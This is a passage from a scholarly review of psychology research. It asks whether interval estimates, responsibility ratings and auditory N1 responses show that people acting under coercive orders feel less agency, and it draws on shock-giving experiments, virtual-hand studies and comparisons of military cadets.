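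In the online replication from Utrecht, participants under orders had no choice of key, but nobody supervised them in person. Orders lengthened their estimates by 21 milliseconds, close to the 25-millisecond difference between having one key and having four in the study by Barlas and Kopp. This similarity suggests that lack of choice may explain the effect of orders, although the two experiments used different delays and different numbers of options. In the 2021 scanner experiment, participants under orders also had no choice, yet their estimates did not lengthen, so lack of choice does not reliably produce the effect.

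Movement also needs to be matched across conditions. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, had people press virtual buttons using motorised arms, alone or while sharing control of the cursor with a computer or another person. With the physical task matched, the type of partner had no overall effect on binding. Nobody gave orders in that experiment, but in the coercion studies an agent may press a key differently when an experimenter is watching her, and that difference in movement could be mistaken for a difference in felt authorship.

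Lack of choice probably explains some of the lengthening of interval estimates under orders, since neutral instructions have also lengthened them in several experiments. These experiments do not compare a neutral instruction with a command under otherwise identical conditions, so they cannot show how much of the lengthening it explains. They also cannot show whether binding falls gradually from free choice through instruction to command, or drops as soon as someone else picks the key.

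## Whether delay estimates measure agency or only causal expectation

Researchers who read a longer interval estimate as a weaker sense of agency assume that binding depends on acting intentionally. Others think binding follows from the belief that one event causes another. On this view, someone who knows that a button sets off a tone will judge the press and the tone to be closer together in time, whoever or whatever presses the button. A change in her estimates would then be weak evidence of a change in her sense of agency.

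Intention and causation are hard to separate because they usually occur together. In the 2002 clock experiment, participants intended the voluntary keypress and had good reason to think it caused the tone, but neither was true of the twitch or the click.

### A machine as the cause

Buehner (2012), in *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future*, separated agency from causal expectation by having a machine press the button. Participants pressed a key at the moment they expected a light to flash. The flash came 500, 900 or 1,300 milliseconds after an earlier event, and the delay stayed constant within a block so that participants could learn it. In one condition, the earlier event was another light, which did not cause the flash. In the other two, a button press triggered the flash, and either the participant or a machine's lever pressed the button. The machine seemed to work by itself,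 but the experimenter controlled it with a hidden remote.

The table gives the average error in milliseconds. A negative number means people expected the flash too early, which Buehner took as a sign of binding.

| Earlier event | First experiment (46 people) | Second experiment (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Another light | +6 | −11 |
| Participant's own press | −27 | −29 |
| Machine's press | −36 | −45 |

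People expected the flash significantly earlier when the first event caused it, and it made no significant difference whether they or the machine pressed the button. Buehner's explanation is that when people already believe one event causes another, they expect the two to be close together and adjust their uncertain sense of time to fit. They expect this because they cannot see causation directly and infer it partly from how closely events follow each other. He also cites his earlier work with Humphreys, in which intentional actions that did not cause the outcome produced no binding.

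His experiments measured when people expected an event, whereas the coercion studies asked people afterwards how long a delay had seemed. The cues also differed, and a moving lever or finger may be easier to time from than a light. Even so, if intention added much to binding, participants' own presses should have produced earlier expectations than the machine's, but on average they produced slightly later ones.

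### A virtual hand

In *Intentional binding without intentional action*, Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019) tried to remove the intention to act while keeping what people saw and felt the same. Participants wore a headset that showed a virtual hand and button. In the active condition, the virtual hand copied their real hand as they pressed the button, and a device on their finger let them feel the press. In the "fake hand" condition, their real hand stayed still while the virtual hand replayed a movement they had recorded earlier, and they felt the same touch. In the "no hand" condition, the button went down by itself. A tone followed after 200, 400 or 800 milliseconds, and participants estimated the delay.

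Delay estimates were as short with the fake hand as in the active condition, and both were shorter than with no hand. If binding required intention, estimates with the fake hand should have resembled those with no hand. Participants in a follow-up experiment reported a stronger sense of agency when they really moved, so felt agency differed between the active and fake-hand conditions even though binding did not. In a blog post, NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), a member of the team notes that the fake hand also lacked the signals that a moving limb sends to the brain. Their absence should have weakened binding, if anything, so it does not explain why the two conditions matched.

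The button appeared to cause the tone in all three conditions, including the one with no hand, so a belief about causation cannot be the whole explanation. Suzuki and colleagues attribute the effect to the way the brain combines signals from several senses when the signals seem to have a common cause. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* (Kirsch and Kunde, 2022) describes two principles of this process. More precise signals have more influence, and people perceive signals as closer together the more they take them to belong to the same event. Seeing a hand approach the button could affect both how precise the signals are and how strongly they seem to belong together.

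### Attempts to repeat the virtual-hand result

Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, suspected that a known bias had hidden a real difference. When people are unsure about a duration, their estimates drift towards the middle of the range they have recently experienced. To reduce this drift, the first experiment grouped trials by delay. The second mixed the delays at random, as Suzuki and colleagues had done. The third also replayed each participant's own recorded movements. Each experiment had 26 participants, and the table shows their average estimates in milliseconds.

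| Experiment | Active | Fake hand | No hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays grouped | 271 | 335 | 308 |
| Delays mixed | 315 | 351 | 346 |
| Delays mixed, own movements replayed | 378 | 410 | 411 |

Delay estimates were shorter in the active condition than with the fake hand in all three experiments, with Bayes factors of about 3,194, 9.5 and 4.1. In the last two experiments, the evidence favoured no difference between the fake hand and no hand. Grouping the delays did not measurably reduce the drift, so the bias does not explain why the original result was different. Wiesing and Zimmermann tentatively suggest that the earlier study's hand tracking was less precise.

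They conclude that binding depends on intention rather than causation, which goes further than their results. A participant who presses the button herself also moves her arm and knows better than an onlooker when the press will come. Either difference could shorten her delay estimates. But their experiments seriously weaken the evidence that acting adds nothing to binding.

Other studies also suggest that delay estimates reflect a mixture of agency and causal expectation. In *The developmental profile of temporal binding*, people judged delays to be shorter when they or an experimenter caused the outcome than when the two events were unrelated, and shortest when they caused it themselves. In *Attribution of Intentional Causation Influences the Perception of Observed Movements*, participants who only watched a movement estimated 542 milliseconds when they thought it was intentional and 560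 when they did not. This difference was significant in the brain scanner only on a one-sided test. If other people's intentions can shorten an estimate, a short estimate does not specifically indicate one's own agency.

### Matching the movement and its predictability

When someone else moves a participant's finger, she does not control the movement and usually cannot predict when it will happen. In *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding*, Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024) made the timing comparably predictable for voluntary movements, passive movements and external events that participants only perceived. Delay estimates were no shorter after voluntary movements than after passive ones, but they were shorter after both kinds of movement than after external events. Kong and colleagues attribute the shortening to sensory integration and to predicting when events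 will happen.

Their result weakens the suggestion by Caspar and colleagues that people experience ordered actions somewhat as if they were passive. If estimates in the passive condition were long mainly because the agent could not predict when the experimenter would push her finger, the similarity between these estimates and those given under orders does not show that ordered actions feel passive.

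Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, raised the related problem that many studies compare a delay after a keypress with a delay between two events that the participant only observes, so the conditions differ in whether the participant moves. They first reproduced the usual effect with such a comparison. Forty people saw a picture change colour after a delay, then held down the space bar for as long as they thought the delay had lasted. Participants underestimated the delay by 149 milliseconds when their keypress caused the change and by 79 milliseconds when the change followed the picture's appearance without a keypress.

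In the next experiment, another 40 people pressed a key in both conditions. In one, the keypress turned a white picture yellow. In the other, the picture had already been changing colour at random, and the keypress triggered one last change that looked like the rest. Participants felt responsible for the change only in the first condition, but they underestimated the delay by similar amounts in both, 131 and 143 milliseconds, and a Bayes factor of 7.4 favoured no difference. The underestimates were similar only on average, as the conditions did differ at the shortest delay.

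This result is a problem for both the causal and the intentional reading, because participants thought the last colour change would have happened anyway. Gutzeit and colleagues suggest that people group together any events that seem to belong to the same episode. But belief in a causal link seems to matter in some settings. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* tests a model that derives binding from causal belief. It cites an earlier experiment in which binding disappeared once people believed that the two events had no causal connection.

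Binding can also change while the causal link stays the same. In *Intentional binding decreases during learning*, Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard (2025) had people learn by trial and error when to press a key to harvest a virtual crop. Each press also produced a tone that was irrelevant to the task. Binding between press and tone fell as people learned, though only when feedback on their timing was imprecise but stable. Causation alone therefore cannot explain the fall. The result also fits poorly with the view that binding measures agency, since people usually report more control as they get better at a task.

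### Reliability of the estimates

The online experiments by Silver and colleagues raise doubts about the measurements. In the first, people judged delays they had caused to be longer than delays they had only watched, the reverse of binding. This difference appeared at delays between 1,000 and 1,800 milliseconds when participants typed an estimate, but only at 200 milliseconds when they reproduced the delay. The exclusion rules also removed 74 of the 210 participants.

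Silver and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to their own design. When participants watched, the delay began with an instant change on the screen, whereas a participant pressing a key might count from her decision, the start of her movement or the press itself. They acknowledge that a better control condition might have changed the result. The same ambiguity exists in the coercion experiments. If a participant hesitates while pressing a key under orders, or starts counting earlier, she will report a longer delay even if her sense of agency is unchanged.

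Estimates also vary greatly between groups. The second and third experiments by Wiesing and Zimmermann were almost identical for participants in the active condition, yet the average estimates were 315 and 378 milliseconds. This 63-millisecond gap is about twice the difference between the active and fake-hand conditions in either experiment. Comparing each person's estimates across conditions removes such group differences, but not changes in how that person estimates over the session or between situations.

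The original coercion effect is also surprisingly large. Gutzeit and colleagues cite a 2019 meta-analysis that found a typical binding effect of about 0.3 standard deviations in interval studies. The first coercion experiment of 2016 implies a difference of roughly 0.66 standard deviations between free choice and orders. The two figures may not use quite the same standard deviation, but it would be odd if two kinds of voluntary keypress differed more than a voluntary keypress usually differs from its control. The 2016 figure may be an overestimate, or something other than binding may have contributed to it.

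### What could lengthen estimates under orders

A person who obeys an order presses the key voluntarily, and the tone follows as reliably as when she chooses freely. A purely causal account therefore does not by itself predict longer delay estimates under orders. The simplest intentional account does not predict them either, because she intends the keypress in both conditions. Supporters of the agency reading have to assume that binding varies with how strongly a voluntary action feels like one's own.

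#### Attention

Schwarz and Weller (2022), in *Distracted to a fault*, showed how much attention can affect results from the clock method. They added a brief, unrelated colour change to the baseline trials, which contain only a keypress or only a tone, and asked 54 people to report the colour. The colour change shifted the perceived times of keypresses and tones by a combined 67 milliseconds, compared with 89 milliseconds when a keypress produced a tone. This difference was not significant, but it was with a different control condition.

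The coercion experiments avoid this problem because free and ordered trials both contain a keypress and a tone, but attention could still affect the delay estimates in another way. In the standard model of time estimation, which Gutzeit and colleagues describe, an internal pacemaker emits pulses and the brain counts them. A distracted person misses some pulses and gives a shorter estimate. If the experimenter's presence distracted agents, their estimates under orders should have been shorter, but they were longer.

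However, free choice may be the more distracting condition. An agent who is wondering whether she should have given the shock may miss pulses that an agent under orders would count. That would produce the observed difference without any change in the sense of agency. But the agent makes her choice before she presses, so this explanation only works if she is still thinking about it during the delay, which lasts less than a second.

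#### Memory load

An agent under orders has to remember which key the experimenter named until she presses it. On the pacemaker model, this too should shorten her estimates if it distracts her from the delay. In one of Schwarz and Weller's conditions, people remembered a colour while timing a single event, and these people judged tones to be about 10 milliseconds later than without the memory task. That shift is small compared with the 67 milliseconds reported in 2016. Remembering one of two keys also takes little effort, and an agent who chooses freely has to remember her own decision too.

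#### Arousal

A stranger standing close by and ordering the agent to hurt someone could well make the agent tense. If tension speeds up the pacemaker, more pulses accumulate and the delay seems longer. Render, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2024) review mixed findings on arousal and binding in *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study*. Fear and anger weakened the part of binding that shifts the perceived time of the action, while red jumping squares, meant to be arousing, strengthened binding in a study that used interval estimates. The effect of arousal seems to depend on whether it is unpleasant, how experimenters produce it and how they measure binding.

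Arousal could explain why the effect was large in the 2016 laboratory study and smaller in the online replication from Utrecht, where a recorded voice gave the orders. It explains less well why orders to harm and orders to spare produced no clear difference, unless the experimenter's presence was stressful whatever the order. Arousal is therefore a serious candidate explanation for part of the effect, and researchers could test it by recording skin conductance, heart rate and pupil size while people make their estimates.

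#### The sound of the order

An order also adds an event before the keypress. Schwarz and Weller found that people judged an event to have happened earlier when a colour change came well before it than when the change came well after it. The difference was 67 milliseconds for tones and only 12 for keypresses. If a spoken order had the same effect, it would shift the judged time of the tone earlier by more than that of the keypress, and so shorten the estimated interval. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard had already concluded in 2018, from a different kind of test, that the added event does not explain the longer estimates.

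#### Belief that one's choice made the difference

An agent who chooses freely knows that the victim would have been spared if she had decided otherwise, but an agent under orders may think that the experimenter decided the outcome. A broader causal account could draw on this difference, since the agent under orders may see the order as the real cause of the shock and her keypress as only a link between the two.

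But she times the tone, and in the 2016 experiments the same tone followed in both conditions whether or not she harmed the victim. The second experiment by Gutzeit and colleagues also counts against this explanation, because people who thought the colour change would have happened anyway underestimated the delay just as much. However, the colour change was harmless, and a belief about who decided to hurt someone may have a stronger effect.

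### How to separate the explanations

A longer average estimate under orders shows that people judged the delay differently in that situation. This is compatible with a weaker sense of agency but does not establish it. Showing that agency was weaker would require evidence that orders changed binding rather than time judgement in general, and that the change in binding went with a change in felt authorship. Suzuki and colleagues similarly ask all research on agency to show effects beyond what causal binding alone would produce.

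One experiment could test several explanations at once. At the start of every trial, the agent would either choose a key or hear an order naming one, and a voice would speak in both conditions. She would then get a signal either to press the key or to listen. On pressing trials, she would estimate the delay between her keypress and a tone. On listening trials, nothing would happen to the victim, and she would estimate the delay between two computer-played tones. Both kinds of trial would involve the same decision or order, the same memory load and the same experimenter nearby.

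Suppose orders lengthened estimates by 67 milliseconds on pressing trials. If orders also lengthened estimates by 60 milliseconds on listening trials, most of the effect would come from arousal or attention, and binding could account for only the other 7. If orders had no effect on listening trials, a general change in timing could not explain the result. Measuring how hard and how quickly the agent pressed would help check whether a more hesitant movement caused the longer estimates.

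The researchers could test the belief about making a difference by telling agents in some free-choice blocks that the computer would sometimes override their choice and decide whether the victim received a shock. The keypress would still cause the tone every time. If this warning lengthened estimates as much as orders did, losing influence over the shock would be enough to explain the effect. They would also ask agents after some trials how much control they had felt. The case for the agency reading would be much stronger if orders lengthened estimates only on pressing trials, and did so most in the agents whose reported control fell most.

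## What people say about their responsibility, and whether it matches the timing measure

If longer interval estimates under orders reflect a weaker sense of agency, people acting under orders should also report feeling less responsible or less in control. They do, and the drop in their ratings is more consistent across studies than the increase in their interval estimates. But the two measures give different results in some conditions, and it is unclear whether the people whose ratings fall most are also those whose estimates lengthen most.

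### The ratings of 2016

Caspar and colleagues collected responsibility ratings only in their second experiment, with 20 women. At the end of the session, each woman rated her responsibility in each condition once, as a percentage. The averages were 87% for free choice, 56% for the active control, 35% for orders and 18% for the passive condition. The 52-point drop from free choice to orders was about 2.2 times the standard deviation of the individual drops, while the equivalent ratio for the interval estimates in the same experiment was below 1.

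Responsibility ratings and interval estimates both changed in the expected direction between free choice and orders, which supports Caspar and colleagues' description of the ratings as an "important cross-validation" of the estimates. The two measures agreed less well in comparisons involving the other conditions. Agents claimed 17 points more responsibility under orders than when the experimenter pushed their finger down (p = 0.014), and 31 points more in free choice than in the active control (p = 0.002), but their interval estimates did not differ significantly in either comparison. Because the sample was small, the mismatch may be smaller than it looks.

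Participants may also have understood "responsible" differently in different conditions. In the two control conditions, the keypress produced a tone and harmed nobody. Ratings in the active control averaged 56%, but that wasn't a typical answer. Their standard deviation was 40 points, and the largest possible value is about 50, so many women must have answered near one end of the scale or the other. Some may have felt entirely responsible for the tone, while others may have seen nothing to be responsible for.

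The women also answered from memory, and those who had been agents first had since spent half the session as victims. Rating all four conditions together may have encouraged the women to exaggerate the differences between them.

### Ratings in later experiments

Later studies asked different questions, but ratings fell under orders in all of them.

| Experiment | What agents rated | Scale | Free choice | Under orders |
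|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar and colleagues, 2016 | Responsibility | 0 to 100 | 86.9 | 34.8 |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2021, in the scanner | Responsibility | Arbitrary units | 855 | 316 |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2021, outside the scanner | Responsibility | Arbitrary units | 915 | 349 |
| Niu and colleagues, 2023 | Control | 1 to 7 | 5.07 | 3.78 |
| Akyüz and colleagues, 2024 | Autonomy | 1 to 9 | 6.00 | 2.50 |

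Responsibility ratings fell sharply under orders even in the scanner, where the average interval estimate did not change. In the 2021 study, agents rated their responsibility after every 12 trials, so poor recall at the end of a long session cannot explain the drop.

The size of the drop seems to depend on what participants were asked. Ratings of responsibility fell by 52% of the scale's range in 2016, while ratings of control fell by 22% in 2023. The drop in autonomy is the easiest to explain, because only the ordered key worked in the online replication. Participants who said that their autonomy was restricted were describing the task correctly.

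### The missing correlation

Niu and colleagues recruited 36 students and analysed data from 27. After each block, participants rated how much control they had over the outcomes of their behaviour. Orders lowered these ratings significantly (p < 0.01), but the pleasantness of the tone did not significantly affect them. Orders lengthened the interval estimates only when the tone was unpleasant. Niu and colleagues found no significant correlation between the estimates and the ratings, and concluded that partly separate mechanisms produce them.

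This last result is weak evidence because the study had only 27 participants. A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and in a sample of this size any value between about −0.38 and 0.38 is non-significant. If the true correlation were 0.3, the study would have had about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. Niu and colleagues would have needed about 85 participants for an 80% chance. Their result is compatible with either no relationship or a moderate one, and they did not report the coefficient, which would have helped readers judge between the two.

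Among the 25 people scanned in the 2021 study, those whose responsibility ratings fell more under orders also tended to show a larger drop in binding (r = 0.38, one-sided p = 0.03). The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.67, so the true relationship could be strong or close to zero.

Studies without coercion have mostly found a weak relationship or none between temporal binding and reported agency. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* reports no significant association in a sample of about 80. The result implies a correlation of roughly 0.1 and makes one much above 0.3 unlikely. But participants answered a general questionnaire about their sense of agency, which may have little to do with how a particular keypress felt. In the virtual-reality experiment *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, 31 people rated their agency over active and passive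 movements at three delays. Stronger binding went with higher ratings in only one of the six combinations, active movement with a delay of 200 milliseconds.

Caspar and colleagues suggest that the wording of the question explains some of the disagreement between studies. People who are asked whether they caused an event can be sure that they did, even if they felt little control over it, and their answers may be unrelated to binding. Judgements of control or responsibility may be more closely related to it. In the 2023 study, participants' answers about control didn't correlate with binding, but the study was small, so this is only weak evidence against the suggestion.

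### Why ratings and estimates might differ

#### Socially acceptable answers

Ratings may reflect a wish to avoid blame. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* describes another influence, demand characteristics, which are the cues participants use to work out what an experimenter expects. If avoiding blame explains the mismatch, ratings should fall more after orders to harm than after orders to spare, and the drop should shrink when agents answer anonymously. Interval estimates should not change in either case. The 2016 questionnaire could not test the first prediction because agents gave a single rating for all their ordered trials, harmful or not.

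People probably report less responsibility under orders partly because they sincerely and accurately judge that somebody else made the decision. A wish to avoid blame does not explain the whole pattern. In the 2016 study, agents claimed more responsibility in free choice, where they hurt someone, than in the harmless active control condition. People who mainly wanted to escape blame would have done the opposite. Barlas and Kopp also found that people rated their control lower when they had only one key to press, although nobody was harmed.

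#### Separate processes

Interval estimates may reflect the feeling of agency, while ratings may reflect the judgement of agency. If the feeling and the judgement depend on separate processes, researchers should be able to change either measure without changing the other, and the correlation between the measures should stay low even in large studies with precise measurements.

Some evidence suggests that explicit ratings and the timing measure can each change without the other. In the Utrecht replication, participants who began with orders later rated their autonomy in free choice at 4.85, compared with 7.04 for those who began with free choice, but the order of the blocks did not change the effect on interval estimates. In *Priming determinist beliefs diminishes implicit (but not explicit) components of self-agency*, binding fell from 100 to 77 milliseconds when the researchers weakened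 participants' belief in free will, while explicit ratings did not fall. This second result is fragile because the drop was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.048).

The 2016 responsibility ratings also fit this explanation. An agent under orders knew that she had pressed the key herself, which gave her a reason to claim more responsibility than when someone pushed her finger, regardless of her interval estimates. But the processes are probably not completely separate if the correlation of 0.38 found in the scanner is real.

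#### An unreliable timing measure

A third possibility is that interval estimates are too noisy to reveal how much orders affect a particular person. A measure's reliability is the share of the variation between people that reflects stable differences rather than chance. Noise weakens correlations in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

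The effect of orders is especially vulnerable to chance error because researchers calculate it by subtracting one average from another. The standard deviations reported for the scanner group imply that people's average errors in free choice and under orders correlated at about 0.93, so people who gave low estimates in one condition tended to give low estimates in the other. Subtraction removes these stable habits but leaves the noise in both averages. Even if each average had an excellent reliability of 0.95, the difference between them would have a reliability of only about 0.25. If the responsibility ratings had a reliability of 0.8, a perfect true relationship would then appear as a correlation of about 0.45. On these assumptions, which nobody has checked, the observed correlation of 0.38 would be close to the maximum.

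If noise is the problem, interval estimates should also correlate poorly with other indirect measures of agency. In *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, Dewey and Knoblich (2014) had people trigger tones with a keypress or listen to tones triggered by a computer. They measured binding and sensory attenuation, the tendency to perceive self-produced sounds as weaker. The two measures did not correlate significantly with each other or with explicit ratings. Both may be unreliable, or they may measure different things.

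Researchers could separate these possibilities by calculating each person's coercion effect twice, once from odd-numbered trials and once from even-numbered ones. If the two values hardly correlated, researchers could not expect the effect to correlate with anything else. If the two values agreed closely but the effect was still unrelated to the ratings, separate processes would be the better explanation.

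### Criticism of the experimental design

Caspar presented this research to a wider audience in her book *Just Following Orders* (2024). *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm*, Lawfare's review of the book, accepts that the interval estimates support what participants say about feeling less responsible, but raises three objections to the experiments.

One objection is that participants may have been trying to please the experimenter. The reviewer suggests that the women in the original study may have obeyed partly to help a young female experimenter get the results she wanted. There is some reason for concern, because participants in the 2016 study read about its aim before it began. Later studies weaken the objection. Responsibility ratings also fell in the 2021, 2023 and 2024 studies, which included men, and the 2021 and 2024 studies used recorded orders. But participants can guess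 what an experimenter expects even when she isn't in the room. Someone who rates her responsibility first for choices and then for orders can easily see which rating should be lower. Such guesses are less likely to affect the interval estimates.

The reviewer also objects to the reversal of roles, because an agent who has already received shocks may feel justified in giving them. In the 2021 study, everyone in the scanner group acted as agent before being a victim, whereas the group outside the scanner had been victims first. Responsibility ratings fell by 539 units in the scanner group and 567 in the other, so earlier shocks do not seem to be necessary for the drop. The comparison is imperfect because the setting also differed, and the scanner group may have expected to be victims later. Akyüz and colleagues removed the reversal and still found longer estimates and lower autonomy, but they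 did not ask about responsibility.

The most serious objection concerns Milgram's idea of an agentic shift, in which responsibility passes from the person who obeys to the person who gives the order. Lawfare points out that Caspar's experiments did not test this idea, because they did not measure how responsible participants thought the experimenter was. The 52-point drop in 2016 shows that agents claimed less responsibility for themselves, but they may not have assigned the difference to anyone. The later ratings also covered only the agent's own responsibility, control or autonomy. Akyüz and colleagues call their result an agentic shift, but a longer interval estimate does not measure whom agents held responsible. The commanders in *Only giving orders?* rated themselves responsible but showed weak binding, and their ratings do not show how responsible the agents thought they were.

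Researchers could test whether responsibility passes to the experimenter by asking agents to rate their own responsibility and the experimenter's separately, in free choice and under orders, without requiring the two ratings to add up to 100. If it does, the experimenter's responsibility rating should rise under orders, and it should rise most among the agents whose own ratings fall most. If her rating hardly changes, agents feel less responsible without holding her more responsible. The same questions would be useful in studies of refusal, where researchers have examined whether responsibility ratings predict who disobeys.

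## Brain responses to the outcomes of ordered actions

Participants choose their interval estimates and responsibility ratings, so a wish to please the experimenter or look innocent can influence both. They have much less control over how strongly their brain responds to a sound in the first tenth of a second. In their second experiment of 2016, Caspar and colleagues recorded this early response, the auditory N1, from the same 20 women who gave the estimates and ratings.

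The agents waited at least two seconds before each keypress and kept still for up to two seconds after the tone, because movement disturbs the recording. The N1 is a negative potential, so a more negative value means a larger response. It averaged −10.70 microvolts when the agents chose freely and −8.15 under orders (p = 0.012), a reduction of about a quarter, although the tone was identical in both conditions. Neither the N1 nor the effect of orders on it depended significantly on whether the victim received a shock.

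Caspar and colleagues suggested that the brain may process the outcome of an ordered action as if the movement had been passive, but their control conditions only partly support this.

| Condition | Average N1 (microvolts) | Voluntary movement | Choice of key | Spoken order before the keypress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | −10.70 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Active control | −11.11 | Yes | Yes | No |
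| Passive | −9.99 | No | No | No |
| Coercive | −8.15 | Yes | No | Yes |

The N1 was slightly smaller in the passive condition than in the active control, but not significantly so (p = 0.086). It was significantly smaller under orders than in the passive condition (p = 0.003). If the N1 measured the sense of agency, these women would have felt less agency when they pressed the key on orders than when the experimenter pushed their finger down. But they rated themselves more responsible under orders.

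A simpler explanation is that the spoken order may have reduced the N1, since only the coercive condition had one before the keypress (see the last column of the table). The N1 to a sound tends to shrink when another sound has come a few seconds earlier. The 2018 experiment by Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard counts against a similar explanation for the interval estimates, but a spoken order could still affect the N1.

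### Why a smaller response is surprising

Caspar and colleagues found that tones evoked a smaller N1 when people produced them under orders than when they chose freely. If people under orders experience the tone as less their own, one would expect a larger N1, because sounds that people produce themselves usually evoke a smaller N1 than the same sounds from another source. The standard explanation for this usual difference is that the brain predicts the sound from its command to the muscles and dampens its response accordingly.

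They answer that this dampening lasts only briefly after a movement, and that their tones, which came at least 200 milliseconds after the keypress, were too late for it. This could explain why the usual pattern was missing, but not why the opposite one appeared. To explain the opposite pattern, they propose that a coercive situation makes the brain reduce its processing of outcomes in advance. A small N1 would then indicate strong agency when the sound is immediate and weak agency when it is delayed. Researchers could check this by comparing the three delays. If some dampening remained at 200 milliseconds, it should partly cancel the effect of free choice at that delay, so the difference between free choice and orders should be larger at 500 and 800 milliseconds.

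Attention is an alternative explanation, because a sound evokes a larger N1 when people attend to it. An agent who has just decided whether to shock someone may care more about what follows, while an agent under orders may be watching the experimenter beside her. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency and outcome processing*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) say attention is unlikely to explain differences in the N1 between groups of participants, since most participants estimated the delays properly and pressed the keys they were told to press, but they do not rule it out. This argument is not very strong, because people can do both tasks without giving the tone their full attention.

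Reduced attention does not easily explain the interval estimates, because distraction should shorten them, but orders lengthened them. To explain both the smaller N1 and the longer estimates, agents would have had to attend less to the tone but no less to the passing time. Playing occasional tones that nobody's keypress had caused would test this directly. If orders also reduced the N1 to these tones, the cause would be something general, such as attention, rather than a change in how the brain responds to the outcomes of a person's own actions.

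### The findings behind the prediction

Caspar and colleagues had predicted a smaller response under orders. They based this on earlier work that, as they describe it, found larger responses to outcomes when people chose an action than when they followed an instruction. But the article they cite, *There Is No Free Won't* (Filevich, Kühn and Haggard, 2013), reports results about brain activity before a decision. Participants saw a signal and pressed a key either quickly or after a short delay. On some trials the signal told them which to do, and on others they decided for themselves. In the 13 people analysed, brain activity shortly before the signal differed between free trials on which they responded quickly and those on which they waited. There was no such difference when they followed instructions.

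An earlier experiment comes closer to the prediction. Filevich and Haggard (2012), in *Grin and bear it!*, had 16 volunteers rest their right hand on a pad while electrodes made their left wrist itch. Lifting the right hand stopped the itch. A coloured circle shown beforehand signalled whether they had to lift the hand, had to endure the itch or could choose. The itch came in three one-second bursts, and the researchers measured a brain response that peaked about 400 milliseconds into a burst, much later than the N1.

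The results were mixed. When people endured the itch, both the first burst (p = 0.04) and the second (p = 0.03) evoked a larger response if they had chosen to endure it. When people lifted their hand, the first burst evoked a smaller response if they had chosen to lift it (p = 0.004). This smaller response goes against the prediction, and it occurred in the condition that more closely resembles the coercion experiments, where agents always make a movement. But people took about a second to lift their hand, so the first burst prompted the movement and was not its outcome. The second burst is a better example of an outcome, because people received it only if they had left their hand in place.

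Filevich and Haggard tentatively attribute the pattern to attention. People who have to lift their hand watch for the itch to react quickly, those who have to endure it try to think of something else, and those who choose fall in between. The researchers also suggest that people may process the consequences of a choice more strongly because they regret not having chosen otherwise. That idea fits the coercion experiments better, though regret is not the same as a sense of agency.

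More recent work suggests that outcomes can evoke weaker responses even without a command to do harm. Giersiepen, Schütz-Bosbach and Kaiser (2024) recorded EEG while 30 people won or lost money after they or a computer had chosen between two items. Feedback about both gains and losses produced more midfrontal theta, a slow rhythm that researchers associate with monitoring one's own performance, when people had chosen for themselves. Theta is a different measure from the N1, but the result is a reason to compare orders with a neutral instruction before attributing a smaller response to coercion.

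### Cadets, lieutenants and privates

The 2020 study repeated the shock experiment with many more people, all men. Caspar and colleagues balanced the order of free choice and commands across pairs, so a gradual decline in the N1 over the session cannot explain the difference between the two conditions. In the first of their two studies, half of the participants were civilian students and half were junior cadets in their first year at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Among the 72 people with usable recordings, the N1 averaged −9.2 microvolts in free choice and −7.1 under orders (p < 0.001). The reduction did not differ significantly between civilians and cadets, or between those who took orders from a uniformed officer and those who took them from a civilian scientist.

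The N1 was again smaller under orders in a larger sample, with a reduction of 2.1 microvolts compared with 2.55 in 2016. But the junior cadets' interval estimates had not lengthened under orders, so this group showed only one of the two supposed signs of weaker agency.

The second study compared new junior cadets with senior cadets and privates. The senior cadets had become lieutenants after about five years, during which the army had trained them to take responsibility for their own decisions and those of the soldiers under them. The privates had served about as long, mainly carrying out orders.

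| Group | Longer estimates under orders | N1, free choice (microvolts) | N1, under orders (microvolts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior cadets (28) | No | −10.3 | −7.7 |
| Senior cadets (30) | Yes | −10.9 | −10.7 |
| Privates (27) | No | −7.8 | −6.9 |

Orders significantly reduced the N1 only in the junior cadets, and significantly lengthened the estimates only in the senior ones. Going by the estimates, only the seniors lost some of their sense of agency under orders, whereas the N1 points to the juniors. Caspar and colleagues accept that the results separate the sense of agency from outcome processing, their term for what the N1 measures. That makes it hard to treat a smaller N1 as independent confirmation that people feel less agency under orders.

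The difference between the groups is not certain. A significant effect in one group and a non-significant one in another may differ only by chance, and the test of whether orders affected the N1 differently across the three groups just missed the usual threshold (p just under 0.06). Still, the senior cadets heard the same kind of spoken order as the juniors and their N1 hardly changed, which is some evidence against the idea that the sound of the order alone reduces the response.

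The researchers suggest that training officers to be accountable keeps their response to outcomes strong even under orders, while serving as a subordinate weakens it even when people choose freely. They measured each person only once, so they cannot show that training changed anyone. People with stronger responses might instead be more likely to stay and become officers. But the junior cadets who later stayed in the army had a smaller N1 than those who left, the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

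Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. The senior cadets had master's degrees, whereas privates need only an elementary school certificate, and other research has found a larger N1 in people with more years of education. Caspar and colleagues reply that junior and senior cadets had similar responses in free choice despite a five-year difference in education. But that comparison leaves out the privates, whose schooling may have differed from both groups'.

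### Scans of people acting on orders

In their 2021 fMRI experiment, Caspar and colleagues scanned 25 agents who gave shocks to someone in the next room and watched the victim's hand by video. Before each trial, a recorded voice gave an order in the coercive condition or said "You can decide" in the free-choice condition. The screen then showed which button would give a shock. The button changed from trial to trial, so agents could decide what to do before they could prepare a particular movement.

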